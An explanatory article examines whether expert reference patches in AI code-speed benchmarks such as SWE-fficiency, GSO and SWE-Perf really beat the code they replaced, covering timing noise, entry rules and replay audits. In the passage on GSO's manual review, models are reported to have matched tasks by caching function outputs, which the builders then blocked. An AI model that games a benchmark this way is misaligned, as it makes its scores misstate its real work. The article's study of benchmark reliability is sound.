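# Whether expert reference solutions in AI benchmarks beat their baselines, and how to check

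## What is a reference solution, and what must be true of it?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers give to different models to compare the results. Many benchmarks pair each task with a *reference solution*, an answer that researchers treat as correct, as a target for the model, or as both. Papers also call it a gold patch, an oracle or a ground truth. A human expert usually writes it, so a model's score depends on the expert's work as well as its own. If the expert made a mistake, or if the expert's version is no better than the one it replaced, the score no longer means what readers think it means.

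The relationship between a reference solution and its baseline is easiest to see in benchmarks that ask a model to make real software faster, because anyone can time the expert's version against the older one. *SWE-FFICIENCY* (Ma, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark of 498 such tasks from nine widely used Python libraries. One task concerns pandas, a library for working with tables of data. A pandas Series is a single labelled column, and its `to_dict` method turns the column into a Python dictionary, which maps each label to its value. The old code produced the label and value pairs one at a time and created a small temporary object for each. A developer rewrote that step to avoid creating the temporary objects, and the code ran 1.38 times as fast.

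The model gets the whole pandas repository (the project's source code) as it stood just before that change, along with a short script that runs slowly. It has to make the script faster by editing the library without breaking anything, and it isn't shown the developer's edit. GPT-5 mini, one of the models that Ma and colleagues tried, took a different approach within the same method and made the code 1.98 times as fast.

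### Baseline, workload, speedup and noise

In this task the developer's edit is the reference solution. Since it takes the form of a code change, or patch, from the project's own history, it is also a *reference patch*. The *baseline* is the version that a reference solution should beat, which for a patch means the code before the change. (In some other benchmarks the expert's code is itself the baseline.)

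The *workload* is the program or test that someone runs to time the code. Ma and colleagues wrote theirs by hand, based on what the developers had said about each change. One workload for NumPy, a library for numerical computing, combines three small random arrays a hundred times, and the script repeats that measurement ten thousand times. A library like pandas does many things, and people can only time it on particular tasks, so whether a patch counts as an improvement can depend on the workload they choose.

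*Speedup* is the baseline's runtime divided by the runtime after the change:

speedup = T(baseline) / T(after the change)

A value above 1 means the code got faster. Some papers instead give the percentage change in runtime, which is 1/s − 1 for a speedup of s. A speedup of 1.20 is a runtime change of 1/1.20 − 1 = −16.7%, not −20%. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses this conversion to put results from different benchmarks on one scale.

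| Speedup | Change in runtime |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | +25.0% |
| 1.00 | 0% |
| 1.05 | −4.8% |
| 1.20 | −16.7% |
| 1.38 | −27.5% |
| 2.00 | −50.0% |
| 10.00 | −90.0% |

A large increase in speedup can correspond to a small difference in runtime change. For example, raising the speedup from 10 to 20 only moves the runtime change from −90% to −95%.

Runtimes also vary when the code hasn't changed. The processor switches between programs, data may or may not already be in fast memory, and other processes compete for the same hardware. Variation like this, unrelated to the change under test, is called *noise*. Sehgal, Panahandeh and colleagues (2026), in *Below the Stopwatch*, measured it by timing unchanged code against itself. Across the 82 code changes in their analysis, two sets of timings of identical code differed by up to 3.5%, after they had excluded one case where the difference exceeded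 5%. A measured speedup of 1.03 could therefore easily be noise. By contrast, Ma and colleagues reproduce a case from pandas in which a developer reported 27.6 milliseconds before a change and 8.6 milliseconds after it, each with a spread of less than 0.1 milliseconds, so the speedup is clear without statistics.

Benchmark builders have to choose a cutoff between those two cases. A *validity rule* is the condition a task had to meet to get into its benchmark. SWE-fficiency, for instance, required the average runtime to fall by more than twice the standard deviation of the timings taken after the edit. Meeting the rule once, on one machine, doesn't guarantee that a task would meet it again.

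### Three jobs, three requirements

The requirements for a reference solution depend on its use. To prove that a task is solvable, it has to run and pass the task's own checks. To serve as the answer key, it has to be correct. To set the speed a model must reach, it has to beat the baseline by more than the noise. A reference can meet one of these requirements and fail another, so verifying one does not verify the rest.

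Solvability is the least demanding of the three. *Good Benchmarks* (Bercovich, 2026), an essay that draws on the making of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for AI agents, requires every task to come with a solution or a convincing argument that one exists. *ContractBench* (2026), which tests how agents handle sequences of calls to online services, applies this idea strictly. Each of its 33 reference solutions had to pass in ten randomised versions of its task, and all 330 runs passed. *CodeWalk* (2026), a method for combining small programming problems into larger ones, requires the starting program to fail every component check and the reference to pass the combined check. Without these conditions, a model might get credit for work that was already done, or its failure might only mean that the task is broken.

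A reference solution should at least pass its own task's tests, but some don't. In tests for *Veritas* (2026), a system that generates checking programs for agent tasks, Terminal-Bench's reference scripts failed their own tests on 22 of 66 tasks. Another 10 gave no verdict, and one environment would not build. These results come from the Veritas team's own setup, so the scripts may have worked elsewhere. But every lab that runs a benchmark has its own setup, and a reference solution that fails there doesn't show that the task can be solved there.

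A reference solution can also pass without showing that the task can be solved from its instructions. Bercovich gives the example of an encryption task whose solution already contains the key. The script passes because its author knew the key, which someone with only the instructions might not be able to find.

An *answer key* is the set of reference answers to questions marked right or wrong, and those answers must do more than run. *DatalogBench* (2026) tests whether models can turn plain-language questions into the query language Datalog. All 136 of its reference programs finish in time and reproduce their expected outputs. *DatalogBench* calls this well-formedness and warns that it is weaker than it looks. If a task's expected outputs were all empty, the reference would still pass these checks.

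Agreement between a reference solution and a check is evidence of correctness only if the two could have disagreed. *BenchEvolver* (2026), a system that turns existing programming tasks into harder ones, therefore compares each reference for a programming-contest problem with a brute-force solver and a separate set of expected outputs, both produced from the problem statement alone. Because neither draws on the reference, a mistake in the reference has a good chance of causing a disagreement. A misleading problem statement could still cause the same error in all three, which the comparison would not detect.

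Speed benchmarks have answer keys too, though they are less visible. *GSO* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark of 102 speed tasks from ten codebases and includes an example test for replacing text in NumPy arrays. One run saves its results to a file, and later runs have to reproduce them. The test compares the dimensions of the result and its first five strings, so any result that matches on those counts as correct for that test. SWE-fficiency instead relies on each project's existing tests, and it counts only the relevant ones that pass with the expert's patch in place. If the expert's patch broke a test, that test would be excluded, and a model could break it too without penalty.

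An answer key can also be correct but too narrow. Bercovich describes tests that authors derived from their own solution and that reject any other valid approach. A benchmark needs both a correct key and marking that accepts correct answers that look different from it.

### Why a target has to beat the baseline

The third requirement comes from the arithmetic of the scores. SWE-fficiency uses the *Speedup Ratio*, a model's speedup divided by the reference patch's speedup on the same task. In the `to_dict` task that is 1.98/1.38, or about 1.43. Written out, with the same baseline timing in both speedups:

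Speedup Ratio = [T(baseline) / T(model)] / [T(baseline) / T(reference)] = T(reference) / T(model)

The baseline's runtime cancels. So the ratio alone cannot reveal whether the reference was any faster than the code it replaced.

If a model leaves the code unchanged, its runtime equals the baseline's, and its Speedup Ratio is 1 divided by the reference's speedup. Against the `to_dict` patch, it would score 1/1.38, or about 0.72, which correctly places it below the expert. Against a reference with a speedup of 1.00, it would score 1.00, the score for matching an expert. Against a reference slower than the baseline, it would score above 1 and appear to have beaten the expert.

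Shetty and colleagues use a pass mark instead of a ratio. A correct patch succeeds if it reaches at least 95% of the reference's speed, so unchanged code would pass whenever the reference's speedup was no more than 1/0.95, or about 1.05. If the speedup is close to that threshold, measurement noise could determine whether unchanged code is scored as expert-level work.

A target needs to be correct as well as fast. A patch that gains its speed by leaving out necessary work sets a target that no correct patch should have to meet. In a speed benchmark, the reference patch usually does all three jobs, and a failure in any of them damages the task.

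### The reference need not be the best solution

A reference solution does not have to be the fastest possible code. GPT-5 mini's patch for `to_dict` was much faster than the developer's, but the developer's patch is still a usable reference because it is a real improvement of known size. Although the model's patch is faster, Ma and colleagues present it as an example of edits that are harder to maintain.

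GSO has a more striking case from Pillow, an image library. Pillow counted the frames in a TIFF file by loading them one after another, and the work grew with the square of the number of frames. The human developer added a simple check. OpenAI's o4-mini instead followed the file's internal pointers from frame to frame and read only a few bytes from each, so the work grew in proportion to the number of frames. Shetty and colleagues call the model's approach fundamentally superior.

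Submissions often match or beat expert references. Chen and colleagues looked at 450 tasks from GSO and SWE-fficiency whose references still met the original validity rules when rerun. On 384 of these, at least one of ten public submissions matched or beat the reference. No single system did that well, because the count uses the best of the ten results on each task, but many expert patches did leave room for improvement. A beatable reference makes a task easier and less useful for separating strong models, but "faster than the expert's patch" is still an accurate description of a submission that beats it. If the reference never beat its baseline, the phrase is still literally true but gives the reader almost no information.

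### Why expert authorship and a merge are not enough

Most reference patches come from pull requests, which are proposals to change a project's code that its maintainers review and then merge (accept) or reject. Reviewers decide whether the change would improve the project, and they can do that without timing anything, so a merge doesn't prove that the patch makes the code faster. Ma and colleagues give the merge some weight as a sign that maintainers found the optimisation worthwhile, which seems fair, since reviewers who know a codebase will stop many bad ideas.

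Pull requests that aim to improve performance often include no timing. *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (Peng, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,130 such pull requests by human developers. Maintainers merged 73.3% of them. Some form of validation appeared in 80.6%, but that could be an argument from reading the code, and only 52.4% of the validated ones gave a performance figure. That is about 42% of the whole sample. The other changes may well have made the code faster, but the record doesn't establish it.

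Saying that a change is meant to speed up code is also weak evidence that it does. Sehgal and colleagues timed 82 pull requests whose authors claimed a performance gain, and found that 32 ran faster, 28 showed no clear change and 22 ran slower. Coding agents wrote all of these pull requests, so the proportions aren't direct evidence about human experts. Another agent wrote the workloads, which may have missed the case that a change was meant for.

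Projects also merge patches for reasons other than speed, such as clearer code, a corrected error or lower memory use, and one patch often has several aims. Shetty and colleagues note that some of their expert commits (recorded code changes) include formatting, documentation and minor restructuring alongside the optimisation. In one pandas task, the human patch reorganised shared sorting functions, made their interfaces consistent and fixed type declarations. Aims can also conflict. Peng and colleagues point out that storing results for reuse can save time but take more memory, while compressing data saves storage but takes more processor time. A patch can therefore do what its author wanted and still make the code slower.

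Even a patch meant only to improve speed may speed up some inputs and slow down others. Ma and colleagues list a NumPy change that sped up small arrays but added overhead for large ones, and a pandas change that slowed short tables to fix a slowdown on long ones. The pandas maintainers knew about this trade-off and accepted it. Someone who timed the pandas patch on a short table would correctly find that the expert had made the code slower.

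Measuring a merged patch can show whether it speeds up a given workload, which the merge alone does not establish. Ma and colleagues wrote workloads for 1,041 merged pull requests that had passed their earlier filters, and 498 passed the final execution check. The rest may have failed for reasons other than bad patches. The keyword search that found the candidates also accepted terms such as "memory usage", and the annotators sometimes had to reconstruct the slow case from the code and the discussion around it.

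## How do coding benchmarks choose their expert patches?

Builders of speed benchmarks start with too many code changes to check by hand, and they filter them in a similar order. They collect changes from public projects, discard those that don't look like speed work, build the software from before and after each remaining change, and usually time both versions. They differ in the workload they choose and in how large or certain a gain must be, so one benchmark can reject a patch that another accepts as an expert reference, even on the same timings.

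### SWE-Perf: existing unit tests

He, Liu and colleagues (2026) built *SWE-Perf*, a benchmark of 140 tasks whose workloads are unit tests, the small automatic checks that developers keep in a project to catch mistakes. They collected 102,241 pull requests from popular repositories and kept the 19,797 that resolved a reported issue and passed their other filters. They then gathered the code from before and after each change, which gave 34,397 distinct codebases. The tests ran successfully on 19,499 of these, and 4,413 pull requests had timings for both versions.

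The first screen used three runs of every unit test, on a single processor core. For each test, the team calculated the share of the runtime that the patch had removed:

gain = (original runtime − modified runtime) / original runtime

The average gain over the three runs had to exceed 0.3, which corresponds to a speedup of about 1.43. The test also had to pass on both versions and run the code the patch changed, and the pull request had to leave the test unchanged. This left 1,696 candidates.

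Three runs are few when there are so many tests to choose from. Xarray, a library for labelled arrays, averages more than 220,000 tests per version, and some could easily look 30% faster by chance even if the patch did not speed them up.

He and colleagues therefore timed the surviving tests again, this time on five cores. They ran three related tests as a warm-up, then timed each test 20 times. They dropped any timing more than one interquartile range (the distance between the first and third quartiles) below the first quartile or above the third. The printed formula for the upper limit has a minus sign, which must be a misprint because it would discard about three quarters of the timings. Finally, they calculated a cautious minimum gain for each test and kept the tests where it exceeded 5%.

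About 8% of the candidates survived (140 of 1,696). The paper does not break down the losses. Some of the rejected candidates probably passed the first screen by luck, because a real 30% gain should usually clear a 5% bar. Noisy tests and the switch from one core to five may also have removed some real improvements.

### How the minimum-gain test works

The idea behind the minimum gain is to handicap the patch and see how large a handicap it can take. The algorithm makes the old code look faster than it was, by a little more each time, until the patched code no longer has a clear lead:

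1. Start with x = 0.
2. Multiply every baseline runtime by 1 − x.
3. Test whether the patched code is still significantly faster than this reduced baseline.
4. If it is, record x, raise it by 0.01 and return to step 2. If not, stop.

The last recorded x is the minimum gain, written δ. SWE-Perf keeps a unit test if δ is greater than 0.05.

Step 3 uses the Mann-Whitney test, which depends only on the order of the timings. The test compares every baseline timing with every patched timing and counts the pairs in which the baseline is slower. The p-value is the probability of a count at least that high if the two versions were equally fast. SWE-Perf requires p to be below 0.1.

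Suppose someone times a unit test five times on each version. Pairing each baseline time with each patched time gives 25 pairs. If there were no real difference between the versions, the baseline would be slower in at least 20 pairs with probability 0.075, and in at least 19 with probability 0.111. So the patch keeps its lead if the baseline is slower in at least 20 pairs.

In an invented test with little noise, the baseline runtimes are 196, 198, 201, 202 and 203 milliseconds, and the patched runtimes are 178, 180, 182, 184 and 186 milliseconds. The averages are 200 and 182, so the patch reduces the average runtime by 9%.

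| x | Reduced baseline runtimes (ms) | Pairs with slower baseline | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 196, 198, 201, 202, 203 | 25 of 25 | 0.004 |
| 0.05 | 186.2, 188.1, 191.0, 191.9, 192.9 | 25 of 25 | 0.004 |
| 0.06 | 184.2, 186.1, 188.9, 189.9, 190.8 | 24 of 25 | 0.008 |
| 0.07 | 182.3, 184.1, 186.9, 187.9, 188.8 | 22 of 25 | 0.028 |
| 0.08 | 180.3, 182.2, 184.9, 185.8, 186.8 | 18 of 25 | 0.155 |

The lead disappears at x = 0.08, so δ is 0.07 and the test stays in the benchmark.

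A noisier test with the same averages might have baseline runtimes of 190, 195, 200, 205 and 210 milliseconds and patched runtimes of 171, 176, 182, 188 and 193. At x = 0.04 the reduced baseline is slower in 20 pairs, but at x = 0.05 it is slower in only 19. δ is therefore 0.04, and SWE-Perf would drop the test even though the average gain is again 9%.

So δ is a cautious figure, not an estimate of how much faster the patch made the code. It falls as noise rises, and more repetitions generally bring it closer to the real gain. The p-value cutoff of 0.1 is lenient by the usual standards, but the handicap makes up for much of that, because a patch with no effect would have to look clearly better than a baseline already reduced by 6% to pass.

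Across SWE-Perf's tasks, the expert patches have an average minimum gain of 10.9%. The unit tests take an average of 0.28 seconds to run before the patch, and a 10.9% gain on a test of that length is about 30 milliseconds.

### GSO: tests written by a language model

Shetty and colleagues used a language model, helped by simple rules about the code changes, to search the histories of popular projects for commits that looked like performance work. They didn't rely on a project already having a suitable test. For each commit, their pipeline gathered the message, the affected files, any linked discussion and the functions through which a user would reach the changed code.

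A language model then used this material to write performance tests. Each test sets up realistic input, times an operation on it and checks that the old and new code give equivalent results. For example, the test for replacing text in NumPy arrays downloads a book from Project Gutenberg, adds 1,000 random strings and performs three replacements on all of it. The pipeline ran the tests on the code before and after each expert commit, and kept the commits that made the code significantly faster on several tests.

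The GSO paper does not put a number on "significantly". Chen and colleagues give the rule as a speedup of at least 1.2 on each selected test, or 1.1 for tasks that would otherwise have few tests. Both invented tests from the SWE-Perf example would fail even the fallback, because 200/182 is just under 1.10. GSO requires a larger gain than SWE-Perf does, so it takes more noise to erase its references' lead.

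Whether an expert commit succeeds in this pipeline also depends on how well the model writes the test workload. Without the wider context of the commit, the model wrote workloads on which 32.5% of commits passed the equivalence checks and showed an improvement, compared with 43.3% when it had that context. The experts' code was the same in both cases, so some commits seemed to fail only because the model had written a poor workload.

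In a final manual review, Shetty and colleagues removed tasks with weak tests or results they could not reproduce, and chose the rest for variety and difficulty, partly by the size of the patch and of its speedup. They also ran language models on some early candidate tasks to look for loopholes. Some expert commits were easy to match by storing a function's output and returning it on the next call. In other cases, repeated calls inside the test had encouraged models to do this, so the team moved the repetition outside the test script. When tests were too narrow, they generated more varied inputs or dropped the task. They finished with 102 tasks.

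This review makes GSO harder to game, but it also means the final tasks are not a random sample of expert optimisations, since the team favoured large, difficult changes with visible gains. Even if these references reliably beat their baselines, ordinary performance patches may do worse.

### SWE-fficiency: workloads written by hand

Ma and colleagues object to using unit tests as workloads. Developers want unit tests to finish quickly and usually measure speed separately, so a unit test may barely exercise the slow case that a patch was meant to fix. Ma and colleagues also tried having a language model write the workloads, but decided to write them by hand.

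The team began with 96,457 merged pull requests from nine repositories. Filtering by description and by the files changed left 9,257. This step excluded any pull request that modified tests, since new tests often mean new behaviour. The team then required a change to the structure of the code, not just its comments, and a working copy of the old software with at least one existing test that ran the changed code. This left 1,041.

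Two of the authors wrote a workload for each of these. They practised on five examples together, then read each pull request and its discussion to work out which case the developer had wanted to speed up. If the developer had posted a timing script, they preferred to use it. Both had to approve every workload. The job took about 200 hours, or roughly 12 minutes per pull request, which is not long to work out the purpose of a change in an unfamiliar part of a large library.

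As a formula, the validity rule from the previous section is:

average runtime before − average runtime after > 2 × standard deviation after

Both invented tests pass. In each, the average times before and after the patch differ by 18 milliseconds, while twice the standard deviation of the patched timings is 6.3 milliseconds for the quiet test and 17.7 for the noisy one. The noisy test passes so narrowly that slightly different timings could have made it fail.

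Unlike the SWE-Perf and GSO rules, this one sets no minimum gain. A patch that cuts a runtime from 100 milliseconds to 99 would qualify if the standard deviation were below 0.5 milliseconds, while one that cuts it to 80 would fail if the standard deviation were above 10. The rule also ignores the spread of the baseline timings. Taking more measurements doesn't make it easier to pass with a tiny gain, though, because the rule compares the gain with the spread of the individual timings. More repetitions make the averages more precise but don't systematically shrink that spread.

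The number of repetitions varies by workload, from five in a script for the parallel computing library Dask to 10,000 in SWE-fficiency's NumPy script that combines three small random arrays. A script for the scientific library SciPy takes 200 measurements and uses only the last 100. Warm-up also varies, because Ma and colleagues kept whatever the original developer had used. They reasoned that adding a warm-up later would change the evidence on which maintainers had accepted the patch. That is a fair reason for a benchmark that aims to copy developers' practice, but the evidence is stronger for some tasks than for others. Five timings, for example, give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation.

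Their experiment with model-written workloads supports the decision to write workloads by hand. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the expert patch and the relevant files, and asked it for a workload that would show the patch's speedup. On 47% of its workloads, the expert patch produced no significant speedup. The hand-written workload showed the larger improvement 76% of the time.

This comparison somewhat favours the hand-written scripts, since a task got into SWE-fficiency only if its script had shown a gain. It also tested only one model, which newer ones have since overtaken. Even so, the model was shown the expert patch and still often missed the case that the patch improved. A missing speedup on a generated workload is therefore weak evidence against a patch. GSO's method still works despite this problem, because it discards tests that show no gain and can generate more, but it may exclude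 good expert patches.

### Other ways of choosing a reference

*FORMULACODE* (Sehgal, Hou and colleagues, 2026) takes its workloads from another source, the benchmarks that developers already maintain for their own projects. Many scientific Python projects run such benchmarks with a tool called airspeed velocity (asv) to track their speed over time. FormulaCode has 957 tasks from 70 repositories, with an average of about 265 of these workloads per task. No one had to guess what to time because the developers had already chosen, but their benchmarks may still miss the code that a particular patch changed.

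The team scraped 105,074 merged pull requests and kept the 26,717 that met fixed rules. Of these, a language model judged that 3,181 were mainly about performance and had a clear enough problem to turn into a task. The team built working environments for 1,232 before stopping for lack of resources. Finally, they timed the expert patch on the project's own workloads, usually with 2 to 40 measurements each.

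A workload counts as changed if a Mann-Whitney test gives p below 0.002. When there are too few measurements to reach that level, it counts as changed if the two versions' 99% confidence intervals don't overlap. These intervals are ranges that allow for uncertainty in the timings. A task needs at least one workload that became significantly faster. The gain can be any size, and the expert patch can still qualify if it slows down other workloads.

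Requiring a patch to appear faster on only one of 265 workloads is a lenient test, even with a strict p-value. If the workloads were independent and all used the Mann-Whitney test, a patch with no effect would have about a 23% chance of appearing faster on at least one. Sehgal, Hou and colleagues checked for this with the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which tightens the threshold when there are many tests. It removed 35 of the 957 tasks, so chance findings of this kind can account for only a small part of the benchmark.

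The references in *PerfCodeBench* are less closely tied to real patches. Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) drew on public repositories and existing benchmark suites for tasks in six languages, including CUDA, which programmers use for Nvidia's graphics processors. They describe the references as "human-designed or expert-inspired" and say they constructed some of the baselines and references themselves. They also made more tasks by varying the input sizes and other settings of good ones. They cut a raw pool of more than 8,000 tasks to 1,854 by removing near-duplicates, unstable tasks and tasks whose reference was no faster than the baseline.

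Any improvement in the median runtime is enough, since the paper gives no minimum margin. The lack of a minimum hardly matters for many of the printed examples, where the margins are wide. One reference for joining two sorted tables takes 89 milliseconds, against the baseline's 976. But a large gain is easier to produce when the benchmark's builders also choose the baseline. In another printed example, a CUDA program that transposes a matrix, the reference timed out while the baseline ran normally, so the reference did not beat its baseline in the run shown.

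Unlike the benchmarks above, *CppPerf* (Ho, Etemadi and Su, 2026) can include a patch without any measured gain. It started with 65,942 commits from C++ projects, and basic filters left 25,715. Two small language models then classified whether each commit was meant to reduce runtime, based on its message and any linked issue. When their classifications differed, one of the models also read the code. This step selected 1,120 commits, of which 493 could be built and passed their tests both before and after the change.

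The authors then reviewed the 493 commits by hand and kept 347. Each commit had to either mention speed explicitly in its message or a linked issue, or contain a recognisable optimisation, such as a better algorithm or fewer memory allocations. Both criteria are evidence of the developer's intent, but a commit could meet either one without making the program faster.

Ho and colleagues timed the projects' existing tests over 31 runs, discarding the first. Only 35 of the 347 patches had a test that became at least 5% faster with p below 0.05. For the other 312, or 90%, the gain is inferred from the commit. They point out that the tests may not run the improved code, or that the gain may be too small to detect above the noise. Both explanations are plausible, so the result doesn't show that the 312 expert patches failed, but it also doesn't establish which of them worked.

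A check of the language models' selections doesn't settle this either. In a random sample of 405 commits, the models classified 15 as speed improvements, and the authors agreed with 13. That 87% precision is based on only 15 commits, and it measures agreement about the purpose of a change, not its effect.

### The six benchmarks compared

| Benchmark | Source of the expert solution | Workload | Repetitions | Threshold for entry | Machines |
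|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Perf | Merged pull requests | Existing unit tests | 3, then 20 | Average gain above 30%, then minimum gain above 5% | Not stated |
| GSO | Commits in project histories | Tests written by a language model | Not stated | Speedup of 1.2, or 1.1 for tasks with few tests | One type |
| SWE-fficiency | Merged pull requests | Scripts written by hand | Varies by workload | Gain above twice the standard deviation after the patch | One type |
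| FormulaCode | Merged pull requests | About 265 project benchmarks per task | Usually 2 to 40 | At least one workload significantly faster | One type |
| PerfCodeBench | Public code, some adapted or written for the benchmark | Programs built for each task | Several, number not stated | Any improvement in the median | One server |
| CppPerf | Commits in project histories | Existing tests | 31, first discarded | No measured gain required | Not stated |

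The choice of workload seems to have a large effect on how many expert patches appear to work. With existing tests, 8% of SWE-Perf's candidates passed the final timing, and 10% of CppPerf's patches showed a significant gain. With hand-written scripts, 48% of SWE-fficiency's candidates passed. In FormulaCode, where a patch had hundreds of chances to show an improvement, the figure was 78%. The candidates and rules differ too much for these percentages to measure the quality of the experts' work. SWE-Perf's candidates, for instance, had already passed a screen that favoured lucky results. But both benchmarks that relied on existing tests found a gain in only about a tenth of cases, which supports the objection that such tests often miss what a patch improves.

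The five benchmarks that require a measured gain admit a task only if the expert patch was faster than the baseline on at least one workload. A borderline patch is more likely to qualify when timing noise favors it, so the speedups recorded at entry will tend to be somewhat too high. This bias should be small for a patch that makes code ten times as fast, but it matters much more near the threshold. SWE-fficiency, FormulaCode and PerfCodeBench set no minimum size for the gain, so they can admit very small improvements.

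The builders used the entry timings to choose the patches, so we can't use those same timings to count how many got in this way. Counting them takes new measurements, preferably on more than one kind of machine. When Chen and colleagues took new measurements for SWE-Perf, GSO and SWE-fficiency, many reference patches no longer met their benchmark's rule for inclusion.

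## Do expert patches still beat the original code when they are run again?

Most of the expert patches still make the code faster on the benchmarks' workloads. In measurements that Chen and colleagues published in July 2026, 609 of the 740 reference patches (82%) beat the baseline every time, but only 461 (62%) met their benchmark's validity rule every time.

### Twelve replays of each patch

A *replay* is a new run of a published reference solution under its benchmark's own rules. Chen and colleagues replayed each patch 12 times, three times on each of four common types of Google Cloud machine. They counted how many patches were faster than the baseline in all 12 replays, and how many also met the original validity rule in all 12. A task that meets the rule every time is *replay-valid*.

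| Benchmark | Reference patches | Faster than the baseline in all 12 replays | Replay-valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102 | 91 (89%) | 39 (38%) |
| SWE-Perf | 140 | 48 (34%) | 11 (8%) |
| SWE-fficiency | 498 | 470 (94%) | 411 (83%) |
| Total | 740 | 609 (82%) | 461 (62%) |

Six of the 740 tasks gave no usable result. The totals count them as failures, although a missing measurement is not evidence that a patch is slow. Leaving them out would change the overall percentages by less than one point. The other 125 patches counted as failures did run, but at least once they did not beat the baseline. Most of those are in SWE-Perf.

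The share of patches that were always faster is the closest measure of whether the expert's code beats the code it replaced. That share is similar for GSO (89%) and SWE-fficiency (94%). The replay-valid share differs much more, at 38% for GSO and 83% for SWE-fficiency, but it depends on each benchmark's rule as well as its patches, so the gap doesn't show that GSO's experts did worse work. SWE-Perf does badly on both measures, mainly because many of its reference patches barely change the runtime.

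### Why a faster patch can fail its benchmark's rule

In GSO, 52 patches beat the baseline in every replay but failed the validity rule at least once. The rule sets a minimum speedup for each test, usually 1.2, so a patch can fall well short of that minimum without being slower than the old code.

Suppose a task has three tests, and the expert patch originally reached speedups of 1.90, 1.50 and 1.22. In a replay, the patched code takes 3% longer on the third test and everything else stays the same. The third speedup falls to 1.22/1.03, or about 1.18, and the task fails even though the patch is still clearly faster on all three tests.

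Each additional test gives the patch another chance to fail. If a task has five tests, and the patch independently has a 98% chance of staying above the threshold on each, it passes a single replay about 90% of the time. To pass all of 12 replays, it has to clear the threshold 60 times, which happens only about 30% of the time.

Patches near the threshold have almost no chance of passing every replay. A patch with a true speedup of exactly 1.2 on some test will measure above 1.2 in about half of its replays. It would pass 12 independent replays about once in 4,096 attempts, even though a speedup of 1.2 is a real and useful gain. GSO probably contains a number of patches like this, because timing noise helped some borderline patches qualify.

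In SWE-fficiency, 59 patches were always faster but not replay-valid. The benchmark's rule compares the average gain with the spread of the timings after the patch, so a patch can fail in a noisier run even if its average gain hasn't changed. The noisy test in the previous section only just passed. If its slowest patched run had taken 195 milliseconds instead of 193, the average gain would have fallen from 18 milliseconds to 17.6, while twice the standard deviation would have risen from 17.7 to 19. The patch would have failed even though the code was still almost 9% faster. In SWE-Perf, 37 patches were always faster but did not always have a minimum gain above 5%.

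A patch that fails the entry rule may still work as a target. Unchanged code reaches GSO's pass mark only when the reference's speedup is about 1.05 or less, so a reference with a speedup of 1.18 is still usable, but one with a speedup of 1.02 is not. The 52 could include both kinds, and the counts don't separate them. Chen and colleagues found that GSO's patches usually keep a comfortable margin over the baseline, so most of the 52 are probably usable.

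### How demanding is twelve out of twelve?

Even a good patch will often fail if it must pass every replay. If a patch has a 95% chance of passing each replay, and the replays are independent, its chance of passing all 12 is 0.95^12, or about 54%. A benchmark in which every patch was like this would lose nearly half its tasks.

| Chance of passing one replay | Chance of passing all 12 |
|---|---|
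| 99% | 89% |
| 95% | 54% |
| 90% | 28% |
| 80% | 7% |
| 50% | 0.02% |

Real replays are unlikely to be fully independent. Rounds on the same type of machine share a processor design, so a patch that passes once there will tend to pass again. In the extreme case, where all three rounds on a machine always agree, the 12 replays are equivalent to only four independent ones, and a patch with a 95% chance of passing each replay would pass all of them 81% of the time. The true figure should lie between 54%, which assumes 12 independent replays, and 81%.

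The all-12 count also treats a task that failed one replay the same as a task that failed all 12. GSO had 63 tasks that were not replay-valid, so between 5% and 62% of the benchmark's 1,224 replays failed, depending on how many times each of those tasks failed. The same calculation gives 8% to 92% for SWE-Perf and 1.5% to 17% for SWE-fficiency. Even at the upper bound, SWE-fficiency's patches met their rule in more than four out of five replays, but the SWE-Perf result could reflect either occasional chance failures or failure in almost every replay.

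Being faster in all 12 replays, however, is strong evidence that a patch speeds up its unit tests. A patch with no effect would be faster in about half of its replays, and would be faster in 12 independent replays only once in 4,096 tries. If none of SWE-Perf's 140 patches had any effect, luck would almost never produce even one that was faster every time, but Chen and colleagues found 48. Even if the 12 replays counted as only four independent ones, luck would produce only about nine. Most of the 48 patches must therefore speed up their unit tests, if only slightly. The other 92 are harder to judge, because a small but real gain can easily fail to show up in one of 12 replays.

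A slightly looser requirement would have kept most of this strength while discarding far fewer good patches. Suppose that passing a replay simply means being faster than the baseline:

| Replays the patch must win | Patch that wins 95% of replays | Patch with no effect |
|---|---|---|
| 12 of 12 | 54% qualify | 0.02% qualify |
| At least 11 of 12 | 88% qualify | 0.3% qualify |
| At least 10 of 12 | 98% qualify | 1.9% qualify |

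Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their rule is conservative and may leave out usable tasks. They defend it because they went on to compare models' patches with the references, and wanted to use only references whose advantage was stable. This is a good reason to be strict, because wrongly dropping a good task only loses some data, while keeping a bad one can distort the results. It justifies using the 39 GSO and 411 SWE-fficiency tasks as a clean set for further work, but it doesn't justify counting all the remaining tasks as expert patches that don't work.

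### What the benchmark's makers have said

Shetty and colleagues had addressed differences between machines before the audit. They ran GSO on one type of Google Cloud machine, with 64 virtual processors and 256 gigabytes of memory, and accepted that raw speedups vary between machines. They argued that GSO's score is much more stable, as long as each task gets enough computing resources, because it compares the model's patch with the expert's patch on the same machine. If a slower processor increases both patches' running times by the same proportion, the comparison doesn't change.

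That argument is sound and consistent with the audit. But the comparison doesn't include the baseline, so a stable score doesn't show that the reference beats the original code.

As of 25 August 2026, the news list in the GSO repository, which Shetty and colleagues maintain, had no reply to the audit. Its latest entry was from February. In July, the audit's discussion page on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and papers, had only an invitation to read the paper and an automated list of similar work.

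### Training records that kept their gains

Expert improvements held up much better in a competition to train a language model quickly. In the NanoGPT speedrun, participants train GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, until its prediction error on a fixed set of text falls to a target. Every run uses a machine with eight Nvidia H100 graphics processors, and the shortest training time wins. Between June 2024 and May 2025, 21 successive records cut the time from 45 minutes to under three, an average speedup of roughly 1.15 times at each step.

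*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) turned these records into tasks for AI agents. An agent gets the training script of one record (the baseline) and has to match the speed of the next record (the reference solution). The team ran every record three times on its own cluster and used the new times for scoring. These closely followed the published times.

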